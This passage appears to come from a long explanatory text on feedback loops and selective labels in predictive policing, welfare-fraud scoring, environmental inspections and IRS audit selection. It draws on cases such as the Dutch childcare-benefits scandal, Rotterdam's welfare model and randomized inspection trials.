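Luck also affects what each check finds. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out its effect with a mathematical model of policing. Some police departments use software to choose which neighbourhoods to patrol, based on past crime records.

The model has one officer and two areas. An urn contains a ball for each recorded incident, red for one area and black for the other. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. He adds another ball of the same colour only if he finds a crime there.

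Some of the assumptions are generous to the police. The officer finds crime at each area's true rate, so he is no stricter in one area than in the other. The software keeps only the number of incidents. In the simplest version, nobody reports crimes, so the area without a patrol adds nothing to the records that day. The aim is to patrol each area in proportion to its share of all crime.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, each should get half the patrols. Ensign and colleagues showed that the urn does not converge to an equal split. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a random value from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. A lower crime rate only slows this process. With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, the final share of red is 60% on average, and 95% of the time it lies between about 50% and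 69%. With 6 red and 4 black, the average is the same, but the range is 30% to 86%. The smaller the starting record, the more the outcome depends on chance in the first few patrols.

If the crime rates differ at all, the result is more extreme. With rates of 10% and 11%, the share of patrols going to the 11% area tends towards 100%, whichever area had more balls at the start. An agency that wanted only to find as much fraud as possible might accept this, since each check on the 11% group finds slightly more fraud on average. But nearly all the fraud in its records would come from that group, when the group's true share is 52%.

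This result describes the very long run. Suppose the 11% group starts with 40 records and the 10% group with 60. Ignoring chance, it would take about 65,000 checks for the 11% group to draw level. At 100 checks a year, the agency would check the wrong group more often for about 650 years. An assessor who finds a stable 60:40 split therefore can't rule out a loop.

The mix of balls in the urn can shift much faster if old data is discarded. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, that started with 609 and 379 past incidents, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed every round. Based on estimated crime rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all of them.

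### Cases reported by outsiders

Most police records also include crimes that residents report, and these don't depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues added them to the urn. Let λ_A and λ_B be the crime rates, with λ_B the larger, and let w_r and w_d be the weights given to reported crimes and to crimes the officer discovers, which add up to 1. If p is area A's true share of crime, its long-run share of patrols is

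s = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − κp], where κ = w_r(λ_A + λ_B) / [w_d(λ_B − λ_A)].

With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, κ is 21 and p is 10/21, so s = 11 − √111, or 46.4%. The other area gets 53.6%. The table shows how this split changes with the weight.

| Weight given to reported crimes | Long-run share of patrols in the 11% area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
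| 100% | 52.4% (the true share of crime) |

Even a few outside reports stop the runaway growth, but some error remains as long as discovered crimes have any weight. The error is larger when the true rates are further apart. With rates of 10% and 20%, and equal weight on outside reports and discovered crimes, the second area gets 73% of the patrols instead of 67%.

A benefits agency could use tips from the public or mismatches with another agency's data in the same way. But the formula depends on people reporting crime equally well in both areas. If neighbours are quicker to report members of A than members of B, the tips add another bias.

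### Correcting the inputs

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the data that go into the software and leaving the software itself unchanged. When the officer discovers a crime, the police keep the record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If he spends 90% of his time in one area, they drop 90% of the crimes he discovers there and 10% of those he discovers in the other. Crimes reported by residents don't need this filter.

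In the example of 100 checks, the agency would keep 40% of the 6 frauds it found in A and 60% of the 4 it found in B. That is 2.4 from each on average, so the new data are balanced. But the old records remain, so the split would take about 20 years to shrink from 60:40 to 55:45.

Weighting each fraud works faster because it discards no data. The agency divides the number of frauds found in each group by the group's share of checks, which gives 6/0.6 = 10 for A and 4/0.4 = 10 for B. Lenders use the same reweighting on accepted loans. Here it brings the split down to 55:45 in five years. It also preserves real differences in fraud rates. If B's fraud rate were 11%, its 40 checks would find 4.4 frauds on average, and the weighted figures would be 10 for A and 11 for B.

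Ensign and colleagues also simulated a year of patrols directed by PredPol, a commercial policing program, 300 times. The share of patrols each area received varied widely between runs. With the filter, it stayed near the correct value but was still noisy. These results come from proofs and simulations, not police trials, and cover only two areas, each described by a single number.

The correction has two limits, which matter more for benefits than the number of areas does. Like reweighting in lending, it needs at least some cases from every group. It also assumes that checks find fraud at the true rate. Suppose 10% of claims in each group are wrong, but investigators also mark a claim as wrong when an honest claimant doesn't answer a letter in time. If 5% of honest claimants in group A and 20% in group B miss the deadline, the recorded hit rates are 14.5% and 28%. Dividing by the number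 of checks doesn't remove this difference, because the checks themselves label some honest claims as wrong.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

Official Dutch papers document both the loop and serious problems with the labels. From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications for rent and childcare benefit staff would check by hand. Every month the model gave each pending application or change a score from 0 to 1, and staff checked as many of the highest-scoring ones as they had time for.

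The finance ministry's letter to parliament of 26 November 2021, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), describes how staff trained the model. They first fitted it to examples of correct and incorrect applications, most of which they had already checked by hand. Later they added applications that the model had selected, with the results of the checks, and refitted it, so its own output fed back into its training. They also added some applications chosen at random.

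Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a second letter from twelve days later, adds that the first training examples, in 2013, included checked cases from the forerunner of a fraud register. These cases correspond to the balls in the urn at the start. The agency's fraud team also kept a watch list. Staff checked every application from the people on it, often for years, and used those results for training too. About half the people in the fraud register were on the list, and the ministry could not establish why the others weren't.

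Past checks could also affect later selections through the model's inputs, because the model counted existing benefit debts as a sign of risk. If a check led the agency to cut a family's benefit and reclaim past payments, the resulting debt could raise the family's next score. Ministerie van Financiën's study of the selections, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, found that rent-benefit claimants selected for a check had an average of 2.9 outstanding debts to the agency, worth €4,450, against 0.8 debts worth €947 among all claimants. These figures show a strong association between debt and selection, but they don't measure the feedback loop, because people in debt may also make more mistakes on their forms.

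Between 2014 and 2019, staff checked about 79,000 people the model selected. The same study compared the people it selected for checks on childcare benefit with everyone who received the benefit.

| Childcare benefit | Selected for a check | All claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
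| Median time since the claimant got a citizen number | 2 years | 28 years |

### Did the Dutch loop make the bias grow?

Amnesty International's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) called the case a "discriminatory loop". The Ministerie van Financiën's account of the nationality indicator complicates that description. Not being Dutch raised a person's score from the start, but the ministry said the effect shrank over the years because the model received more and more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The agency dropped the indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for rent benefit after April 2019.

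Training data can help correct a mistaken suspicion when they include the checks that found nothing. A benefits agency checks the people it distrusts, and each honest claimant it finds is evidence against the suspicion. A lender lacks this evidence because it gets no outcomes for the people it distrusts. The agency learns little about the people it trusts, except through random checks. The urn model cannot correct a mistaken suspicion in this way because it counts only the crimes found.

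Yet the people at the top of the list hardly changed. In one month of 2019, 21% of the 1,000 highest childcare scores still belonged to people without Dutch nationality, although the model no longer used nationality as an indicator. It still used the age of a person's citizen number, which the agency had included to show how long someone had been in the country. Low income and living alone also raised the score. This is evidence that the bias persisted, but it does not show that the bias grew. The ministry said it could not reconstruct each indicator's influence over time because the indicators and their weights kept changing.

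The quality of the labels is a stronger reason to suspect that the loop did harm. Ministerie van Financiën's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* gives the results of 26,054 childcare checks. Staff stopped the benefit in 39% of cases, lowered it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. An agency could cite the stopped and lowered benefits as proof that the model found the right people.

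Staff sent 18,306 letters asking for documents, and in 7,946 cases no documents came back. By law, the agency had to send a reminder before it could stop a benefit for lack of a full reply. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases where staff stopped the benefit, they had sent a letter but no reminder. Some of these claimants will have replied and turned out not to qualify, but others may have been entitled to the money and missed one letter. The ministry also admitted that the agency sometimes failed to record documents people had sent, and that it treated a whole claim as unjustified if a parent had left a small part of the childcare bill unpaid.

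If the agency then used such a claim as an example of an incorrect application, the model learned to flag people who struggle with paperwork. As with blocked payments, such errors tend to stay in the labels unless someone challenges them, and people objected in only 1,619 of the 26,054 cases.

Investigators could also fill the records with cases from one group without using the model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. If 10% of them had made a mistake, that search alone would have produced about 600 cases, while the same mistakes by applicants of other nationalities would have gone unrecorded. Amnesty International adds that the tax authority had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to pay for its fraud detection, which gave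 staff a reason to find errors even where there were none.

### The agency's defence

The agency and the ministry defended parts of the system. They said that staff made every decision themselves, without knowing the score or the reason for the selection, and that the aim was to catch errors early, before families had to repay large sums. They also said that people on low incomes would feature heavily in any search for large errors because they receive the highest benefits. According to their defence, the nationality indicator recorded only whether someone had Dutch nationality, treated dual nationals as Dutch and could never lead to a check by itself. The government told Amnesty that this was not using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied that a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship still separates people by nationality.

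Hiding the score from staff partly protects the labels, because investigators can't record an error just to match it. It doesn't help if the rules require a claim to be recorded as wrong whenever a signature is missing.

The agency gave its most detailed defence in a later study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Staff who had not worked on the original checks compared 600 childcare applications selected by the model with 600 selected because the benefit was high. They found no sign that the agency had handled the model's selections more harshly. Two professors reviewed the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable.

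The one clear difference was that, after the check, staff marked 233 of the model's 600 childcare cases for special treatment, compared with 186 of the others. The mark meant that staff would check every later application or change by hand, so one check led directly to the next. Staff asked for new evidence in only seven of the 233 cases. The study deliberately excluded the question of whether the model had selected the right people. The agency applied the rules strictly to everyone at the time, so people could be treated equally and still unfairly.

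The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined the finance minister in 2021. By then the agency had stopped using the model, at first because it needed the staff for complaints and then, in July 2020, because the model broke data protection rules. The ministry concluded in a letter of April 2022 that the agency should not have used the model in this form (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022). It also corrected its earlier account by stating that other teams had used the scores too, for instance to choose addresses for joint inspections. An assessor should therefore trace where the scores went and not rely on the stated purpose.

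The scandal was much wider than the model. The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, many of whom fell into debt, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Of the roughly 80,000 people the model selected, the state has recognised about 5,500 as victims of the scandal. In December 2024 the agency was testing a new model for rent benefit. It argued that it still had to select applications by risk because it could not check them all by hand.

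### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam also trained a model on its own past investigations, but the evidence for a loop is incomplete. From 2017 to 2021 the city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and picked an average of about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year for investigation. Journalists obtained the model, its code and, through the city's mistake, the training data. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the journalists' tests.

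The model learned from people the city had already investigated, each labelled as fraud or no fraud. There were 12,707 past investigations, according to an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Braun and colleagues note that these training data do not represent all recipients. For example, if the city had investigated only those young women who looked suspicious, the model might predict more fraud among young women in general.

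To show that the feedback loop is complete, an assessor would also have to find investigations prompted by the model among the training cases of a later version. A list of the training cases with the date and reason for each investigation would show whether there are any. The model's 315 features also need checking, since they include caseworkers' comments and dozens of records of appointments and other contacts. If an investigation adds appointments and comments to someone's file, it may change that person's next score even if it finds nothing wrong.

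To test how gender affected the scores, the journalists made two copies of the data, changed everybody's gender to male in one and female in the other, and compared the results. They did the same for other features. Women, young people, parents and people with poor Dutch were among those who scored higher. The model therefore treated otherwise identical people differently, but the journalists could not check whether these differences matched real differences in fraud because the city did not release investigation results broken down by group.

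The city's evaluation found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks found fraud in 10% of cases, checks based on the model would find it in 15%. The city had also written code to test whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but told the journalists that it had never used the code.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. It said internal assessments had found bias it could not remove. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city had by then investigated thousands of people with high scores, and hundreds had lost their benefits. Rotterdam is a documented case of a biased model trained on selective labels, but not yet of a feedback loop.

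### Harm without a documented loop

Denmark's welfare authority uses an algorithm called "Model Abroad", which relies partly on nationality, to look for people who have left the country but still receive benefits. Amnesty International's study of the Danish system, *Coded Injustice* (2024), found that 90% of the cases opened because of this algorithm did not involve fraud, as reported in Fortune's *Denmark renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024).

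A hit rate of 10% means that the authority investigates nine innocent people for each one who has broken the rules. Judging whether the model is better than chance also requires the hit rate of random checks. If random checks found fraud in 1% of cases, the model would be ten times better than chance, but if they found it in 15%, the model would be worse than chance. The model's hit rate isn't evidence of a loop either, because an assessor would need to know whether the results of these cases go back into the model. Amnesty's main objection is that using citizenship in this way is discrimination in itself, whatever the hit rate.

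Michigan falsely accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud using a detection system called MiDAS. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) traces the history of MiDAS and five other American systems. A single administrative decision started MiDAS, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Dedyaev concludes that even the reformed system has not gone back to supporting claimants.

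His explanation is that officials can count recovered money and detected violations in the budget, but not prevented harm, so ordinary political pressure pushes an agency towards more control. This can happen without any retraining, but it becomes a feedback loop in the sense used here if the pressure also changes the labels, as when staff who must recover a certain sum start to record minor mistakes as fraud. The evidence on Michigan shows that many people were falsely accused, which is reason enough to stop a system, but it does not prove that a model's errors came from training on its own results.

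Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the city's attempt to prevent such failures. Such work usually begins by comparing how often a model flags different groups, which many agencies have never done. France's social security agency, for example, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

Equal flagging rates would not rule out a loop. Suppose an agency forces its model to select 50 people each from groups A and B, and the 60:40 split in the records starts to fade. Within each group, the model may still select single parents more often because past investigators did. Single parents' share of the records can then persist or grow while the comparison between A and B shows no difference. To detect this, the agency would have to examine the figures for single parents separately or check some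 claimants at random.

Outsiders often can't find out how a system chooses people. Several Dutch authorities pooled their data in a system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to privacy. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the state kept the risk model secret even from parliament and the judges, arguing that fraudsters could use the details to escape detection.

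That is a reasonable argument for hiding the indicators and their weights, but a much weaker one for hiding how the agency chose its training cases. An agency could publish how many cases came from random checks, tips, a watch list and the model's own selections, with the hit rate for each, and a fraudster would learn almost nothing useful. The Dutch finance ministry recommended random samples and control groups after studying the childcare model.

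Amnesty International no longer thinks that better data are enough. *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls on all states to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. Amnesty considers technical measures against discrimination ineffective and human review an insufficient safeguard. The urn correction can answer only part of this objection. It can stop an agency from mistaking its own past scrutiny for evidence of fraud, but even a perfectly accurate model would place honest people under suspicion because they resemble others who broke the rules.

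## Choosing audits and inspections that are hard to evade

Fraud rates, which the benefits examples held fixed, can change in response to inspections. People who can guess where an agency will look may comply there and break the rules elsewhere. The agency then records good behaviour among those it checks and has no data on the rest. Inspections therefore have to deter offences as well as find them, and how well they deter depends on what people know about how the agency chooses whom to inspect.

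### When secrecy helps and when it doesn't

Suppose each of 100 firms can save 100 a year by breaking a safety rule, but must pay a fine of 500 if an inspector visits and finds the violation. If the regulator inspects 25 firms at random, a firm that breaks the rule has a one-in-four chance of a fine. The expected fine of 125 is more than the saving of 100, so all 100 firms comply. If the regulator announces the 25 names in advance, those 25 comply and the other 75 break the rule at no risk.

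With only 10 inspections, announcing which firms will be inspected works better than choosing them at random. Random checks make the average fine 50, which is less than the saving from not complying, so no firm complies. Announced checks get the 10 listed firms to comply. Random checks become the better choice at 20 inspections, where the average fine equals the saving.

A regulator with 10 inspections can do much better by combining the two methods: publishing a list of 49 firms and choosing which ones to inspect at random from that list. Each listed firm would expect to pay about 102 if it didn't comply, so all 49 comply. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) uses an economic model of policing to show that short periods of intense checks on one group or place can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime, even if the police choose the target at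 random.

| Inspections | How the regulator chooses | Firms that comply | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | At random from all 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 25 | Names announced in advance | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | At random from all 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | Names announced in advance | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | At random from a published list of 49 | 49 | 0 |

The cost of complying matters as much as the number of inspections. If the firms saved 200 by breaking the rule, 25 random inspections would deter nobody, and the regulator would need more than 40. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) makes this argument about school exams, using police and speeding drivers as a metaphor. When the required effort is hard to make, incentives have to be concentrated, so a school whose pupils find learning hard should announce exactly what the test will cover.

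The last column of the table shows that hit rates can be a misleading way to judge inspections. With 25 inspections, the regulator finds no violations under either method, even though every firm complies under one and 75 firms don't under the other. With 10 random inspections, every visit finds a violation because the policy deters no one, yet a regulator that had to justify its budget by the fines it collected would prefer this result to full compliance.

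A predictive model can let firms know in advance whether they will be inspected. Suppose a regulator always visits the 25 firms out of 100 with the highest risk scores, and firms can work out their scores. The other 75 then know they won't be inspected. The 25 comply, and the regulator records no violations. When it retrains the model on those records, the model gives firms of this kind low scores, so the regulator inspects others the next year. If firms can follow the change, the new 25 comply in turn. As long as this continues, the records show no violations, even though three quarters of the firms break the rule every year.

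The example assumes that firms know the odds and that inspectors notice every violation. If firms learned to hide half their violations, 25 random inspections would cost a rule-breaker only 62.5 on average, and all 100 firms would go back to breaking the rule.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

Air-pollution monitoring in the United States shows how people respond when they know the schedule in advance. To save money, many sites measure particulate matter (tiny airborne particles, such as soot) only one day in six. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes the coming year's dates on its website.

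*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate particle levels on days when the monitors were off. Around sites on the six-day schedule, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when the same county had recently had clean air. There was no gap after a monitor closed or around sites that measured every day. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the schedule.

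Counties are penalised for dirty air, which may explain why local governments organise the response. They issue public warnings that ask residents to pollute less. Zou found that, in 346 cities and metropolitan areas, a warning was 10% more likely on days when air quality was monitored.

A gap of 1.6% can determine whether a county passes. One limit during the study was a three-year average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If the air averaged 15.2 on unmonitored days and was 1.6% cleaner on monitored ones, the monitor would record 14.96. This assumes that pollution at ground level changes by the same percentage as the satellite measure, which covers the whole column of air at about 10:30 a.m. Measuring every day would remove the opportunity, but it costs about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000, or roughly $12 million more a year for the approximately 600 sites on the six-day schedule.

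Local governments often run the air-quality monitors, so they can switch them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped working when those governments forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters that did. The missing readings are like selective labels, except that the party under inspection decides which ones go missing.

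Neither study involves a predictive model, but both show behaviour that would affect one. If an agency used the monitors' readings to train a model for choosing which counties to inspect, it would be training the model on the cleaner days.

### Fish sellers who learned the schedule

Zou's evidence comes from a single timetable, so it can't show how much a less predictable one would help. An experiment in Chile tested this. Every September, the country bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, while the fish reproduce. In 2015 the national fisheries service let researchers randomize which markets its inspectors visited and when. A seller caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

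The trial, described in *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), covered 106 groups of sellers, each of which moves between the same street markets on fixed days of the week. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a regular schedule, such as every Tuesday morning, and 44 on days that the researchers varied. The other 23 had no extra inspections. To find out what the sellers did, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers, who made about 900 visits to stalls and asked for hake even when none was on display.

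Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls willing to sell hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets that had no inspections. Regular inspections cut it by 6 points, which could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects probably isn't. The same sellers also tended to sell more hake in markets where they had never met an inspector. This is weaker evidence, because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within each group.

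More frequent inspections did not help. Two visits a week reduced sales by 7 points and one visit a week by 16, although this difference could be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the result with a model in which each visit raises a seller's estimate of how often inspectors come, which discourages her, but also shows her how they search. She may notice, for example, that they never open the cooler at the back of the stall.

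The shoppers saw sellers use this knowledge. Some hid the hake. Others put it on ice and said they had bought it in August and frozen it. Many of these sellers admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh, but inspectors rarely fined them. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these two tactics, while none did in markets far from any inspections.

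These tricks can make inspections look more effective than they are. In markets where inspections were the only measure, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 18 percentage points, but the share selling it in any form fell by 13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A model trained on the inspectors' fines would classify sellers of "frozen" fish as compliant and direct inspections away from them. An assessor can check for this by comparing inspection results with evidence collected without the inspected party's knowledge, such as the undercover shoppers' observations in this study.

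The model behind the trial leads to the same conclusion about capacity as the case of the 100 firms. Unpredictable visits work best in the long run if inspectors can make enough of them to deter sellers in every market. Otherwise, inspectors do better to concentrate on one market and accept that sellers will use the others. The trial lasted only a month, so it tested what happens while sellers are still learning.

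A leaflet and letter campaign asking consumers not to buy hake in September did about as well as inspections, cutting availability by 13 percentage points. Sellers did not hide fish from informed customers, because they could not sell to people who didn't want it. The government later expanded the campaign.

### Inspectors who know where to look

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat that seems at first to contradict the case for random checks. The regulator doubled its inspection rate for one group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments, each of these factories could expect one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about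 three a year.

The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly, and they found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. To separate the effect of more visits from the effect of random ones, the researchers fitted an economic model. It indicates that half of the plants get less than one chosen visit a year, while those the regulator expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. In simulations, the chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment measured the weak effect of the random visits directly, but the threefold difference depends on the model.

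The Chilean and Indian results are compatible because the trials tested different choices. The Chilean trial varied whether sellers could foresee a visit, while the Indian trial varied who chose the plants to inspect. The Indian regulator knew something useful about the plants, and visiting clean plants achieves little when a few dirty ones cause most of the harm. In the example of 100 firms, a regulator that knew which 20 did the most damage could spread its 10 inspections at random among them. Those 20 firms would not know when the inspector would come, but each would face an average fine of 250 for breaking the rules and would therefore comply.

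The Indian inspectors used their own judgement, not a predictive model. Duflo and colleagues found that the inspectors still had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A model might supply some of that information. But if the regulator trained the model only on inspections the regulator had chosen, half of the plants would contribute very few labels, and, as in the urn model, the records could reflect past visits more than actual violations. The random inspections were a weak deterrent, but they could find violations at plants that nobody suspected.

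### How the US tax authority selects returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses some audits with predictive models and others at random, and it does enough of each for researchers to study both. It selected 0.53% of the roughly 148 million individual tax returns filed for 2014 for ordinary audits. If it had chosen those returns by lottery, it would have needed a penalty of almost $19,000 to deter someone from cheating by $100. It therefore has to concentrate on suspicious returns, and it keeps its selection methods confidential so that people can't adjust their returns to avoid an audit.

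One of the main tools the IRS uses to choose audits is the Discriminant Function, or DIF, a score for how likely an audit is to change the tax due by a significant amount. The score comes from a modified form of linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of recorded features that best separates two classes, here correct and incorrect returns. Returns with higher scores are more likely to be audited. In programmes that look at a whole return, an examiner then decides which entries to question.

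The IRS treats the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) differently. The credit is a payment to working people on low and middle incomes, worth up to $6,143 in 2014 for a family with three or more children. At least 40% of individual audits in recent years have been of people who claim it. This emphasis dates from a 1997 political deal in which Congress kept funding the credit in return for stricter enforcement.

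A system called the Dependent Database selected the returns for about three quarters of the EITC audits for 2014. It combines fixed rules with risk scores, using tax returns and outside records such as births and custody decisions. No one reviews its selections. Almost all EITC audits are done by mail, and in about two thirds of them the IRS holds the refund until the audit ends. If the taxpayer does not reply in time, the IRS usually denies the claim.

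A refused claim may mean only that a parent did not reply in time, as in the Dutch childcare checks. An assessor would need to know whether the IRS uses such results as labels when it updates the Dependent Database's risk scores.

### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so it could not directly compare audit rates by race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers using two methods, one that tends to underestimate it and one that tends to overestimate it.

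Two hypothetical neighbourhoods of equal size show how the low estimate works. In the first, each resident has an 80% probability of being Black and the audit rate is 1.2%. In the second, the probability is 10% and the audit rate is 0.5%. The estimate counts each resident as 80% Black and 20% non-Black in the first neighbourhood, and as 10% Black and 90% non-Black in the second. The average audit rates are then 1.12% for Black taxpayers and 0.63% for others, a gap of about 0.5 percentage points. This understates the real gap if the IRS audits Black residents more often than other residents within each neighbourhood.

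The high estimate comes from drawing a straight line through the two audit rates and extending it to probabilities of 0% and 100%. The audit rate rises by 0.7 points while the probability rises by 70 points, so the gap is 1 point. This overstates the gap if people of any race face more audits when they live in neighbourhoods with many Black residents, for instance because incomes there are lower. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues checked the conditions on about 2.5 million returns matched to North Carolina voter records, which list voters' race, and found that both held.

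On the real data, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, but that explains only part of the gap. Among EITC claimants, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate for others. The gap was much smaller among people who did not claim the credit.

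Larger tax debts do not explain the gap in audit rates either. When the researchers sorted EITC claimants into ten groups by how much tax they had failed to report, the audit rate was higher for Black claimants in every group.

### What the model is asked to find

Elzayn and colleagues looked for the cause by building their own selection models and trying different targets. They used 71,878 audits that the IRS had chosen at random, so selective labels could not distort the results.

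The IRS says that its main EITC programme looks for credits that people claimed but were not entitled to. This choice matters because people can also cheat by hiding income. A plumber might leave out so much of his business income that he appears poor enough for the EITC. He underpays by $9,000 in total, including $2,500 in credit he should not have received. An aunt receives $3,000 too much by claiming the credit for a niece who lived with her for only five months of the year, when the rule requires more than six. A model that predicts wrongly claimed credits ranks the aunt above the plumber, while one that predicts the total amount underpaid reverses the order.

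The simulated models selected Black claimants more often than others when targeting wrongly claimed credits, but less often when targeting all unpaid tax. The EITC claimants who hid the most tax tended to have business income and were disproportionately non-Black. Errors over which children a taxpayer may claim were more common on Black taxpayers' returns.

The choice of target does not fully explain the actual gap, which is larger than the differences in wrongly claimed credits would produce. The researchers found signs that some of the model's features, such as indirect evidence of who has custody of a child, predict errors less well for some groups than for others. This part of the explanation is tentative because they could not publish the details of the IRS's model.

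This case shows that a racial gap does not prove there is a feedback loop. The simulated models were trained on a random sample, unaffected by past selections, and still chose Black claimants more often when they were designed to detect only wrongly claimed credits. Better training data alone would not remove the gap, so the IRS would have to change what the model is designed to detect. According to the simulations, it could then keep the number of EITC audits the same, recover more unpaid tax and audit a smaller share of Black taxpayers. Each audit would cost more because checking business income takes longer than checking a child's address.

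### How the target changes audits by income

The same choice affects how the IRS divides audits between rich and poor. Two invented tax returns show why.

| | Return A | Return B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a significant error | 90% | 40% |
| Average tax owed if there is one | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected extra tax | $900 | $8,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $50 | $1,000 |
| Expected extra tax per dollar spent | $18 | $8 |

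Return A resembles a simple return that the IRS can check by post, and return B resembles that of a wealthy person with complicated affairs. If the agency uses a model that predicts whether a return contains an error, it will choose A. If the model predicts the amount of the error instead, the agency will choose B. If the agency then divides that amount by the cost of the audit, it will choose A again.

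Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared these targets on the random audits. They defined an error as more than $200 of unreported tax. Errors were most frequent, and the average unreported tax was highest, among people with the highest incomes. Yet after 2010 the IRS audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 more often than any higher-income tenth of the population.

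More powerful models that predicted only whether there was an error were more accurate, but they moved audits from high earners to middle earners. Predicting the amount of the error moved audits strongly towards high earners and brought in more revenue. Keeping the yes-or-no target and applying standard fairness corrections across income groups reduced some of the differences, but revenue fell steeply. Maximising revenue per dollar of audit cost directed nearly all the audits at people on lower incomes.

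That last result depends on what counts as revenue. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners yields more than $12, against $5 for people with below-median incomes. The results likely differ in part because Black and colleagues counted only the tax an audit uncovered and the examiner's time, while Boning and colleagues also counted what people went on to pay after an audit. An agency that optimises a narrow measure of return could therefore choose audits that are both less profitable and less fair.

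Staffing also limits which audits are possible. A model that ranks complicated returns first will not change who gets audited if nobody is free to audit those returns. Between 2010 and 2019, the IRS lost 15% of the examiners who audit by mail and 25 to 40% of those who meet taxpayers in person. Between 2010 and 2016, the overall audit rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, and the rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% to 2.2%.

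### What random audits contribute

These studies were possible because the IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers through its National Research Program. Examiners check about 15,000 returns a year almost line by line. The sample overrepresents some kinds of returns, and weights correct for this so that it represents the whole country.

These audits cover one return in 10,000, too few to deter fraud. On those odds alone, deterring a $100 fraud would take a penalty of about $1 million. The IRS uses the audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid (about $441 billion a year in one estimate) and how much it wrongly pays out in credits, and to train the DIF score. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) stress in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS does not train DIF on its ordinary audits. The score therefore does not learn from its own selections, and someone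 it ranks as safe can still appear in the next version's training data. The Dutch benefits model, by contrast, learned largely from cases it had chosen.

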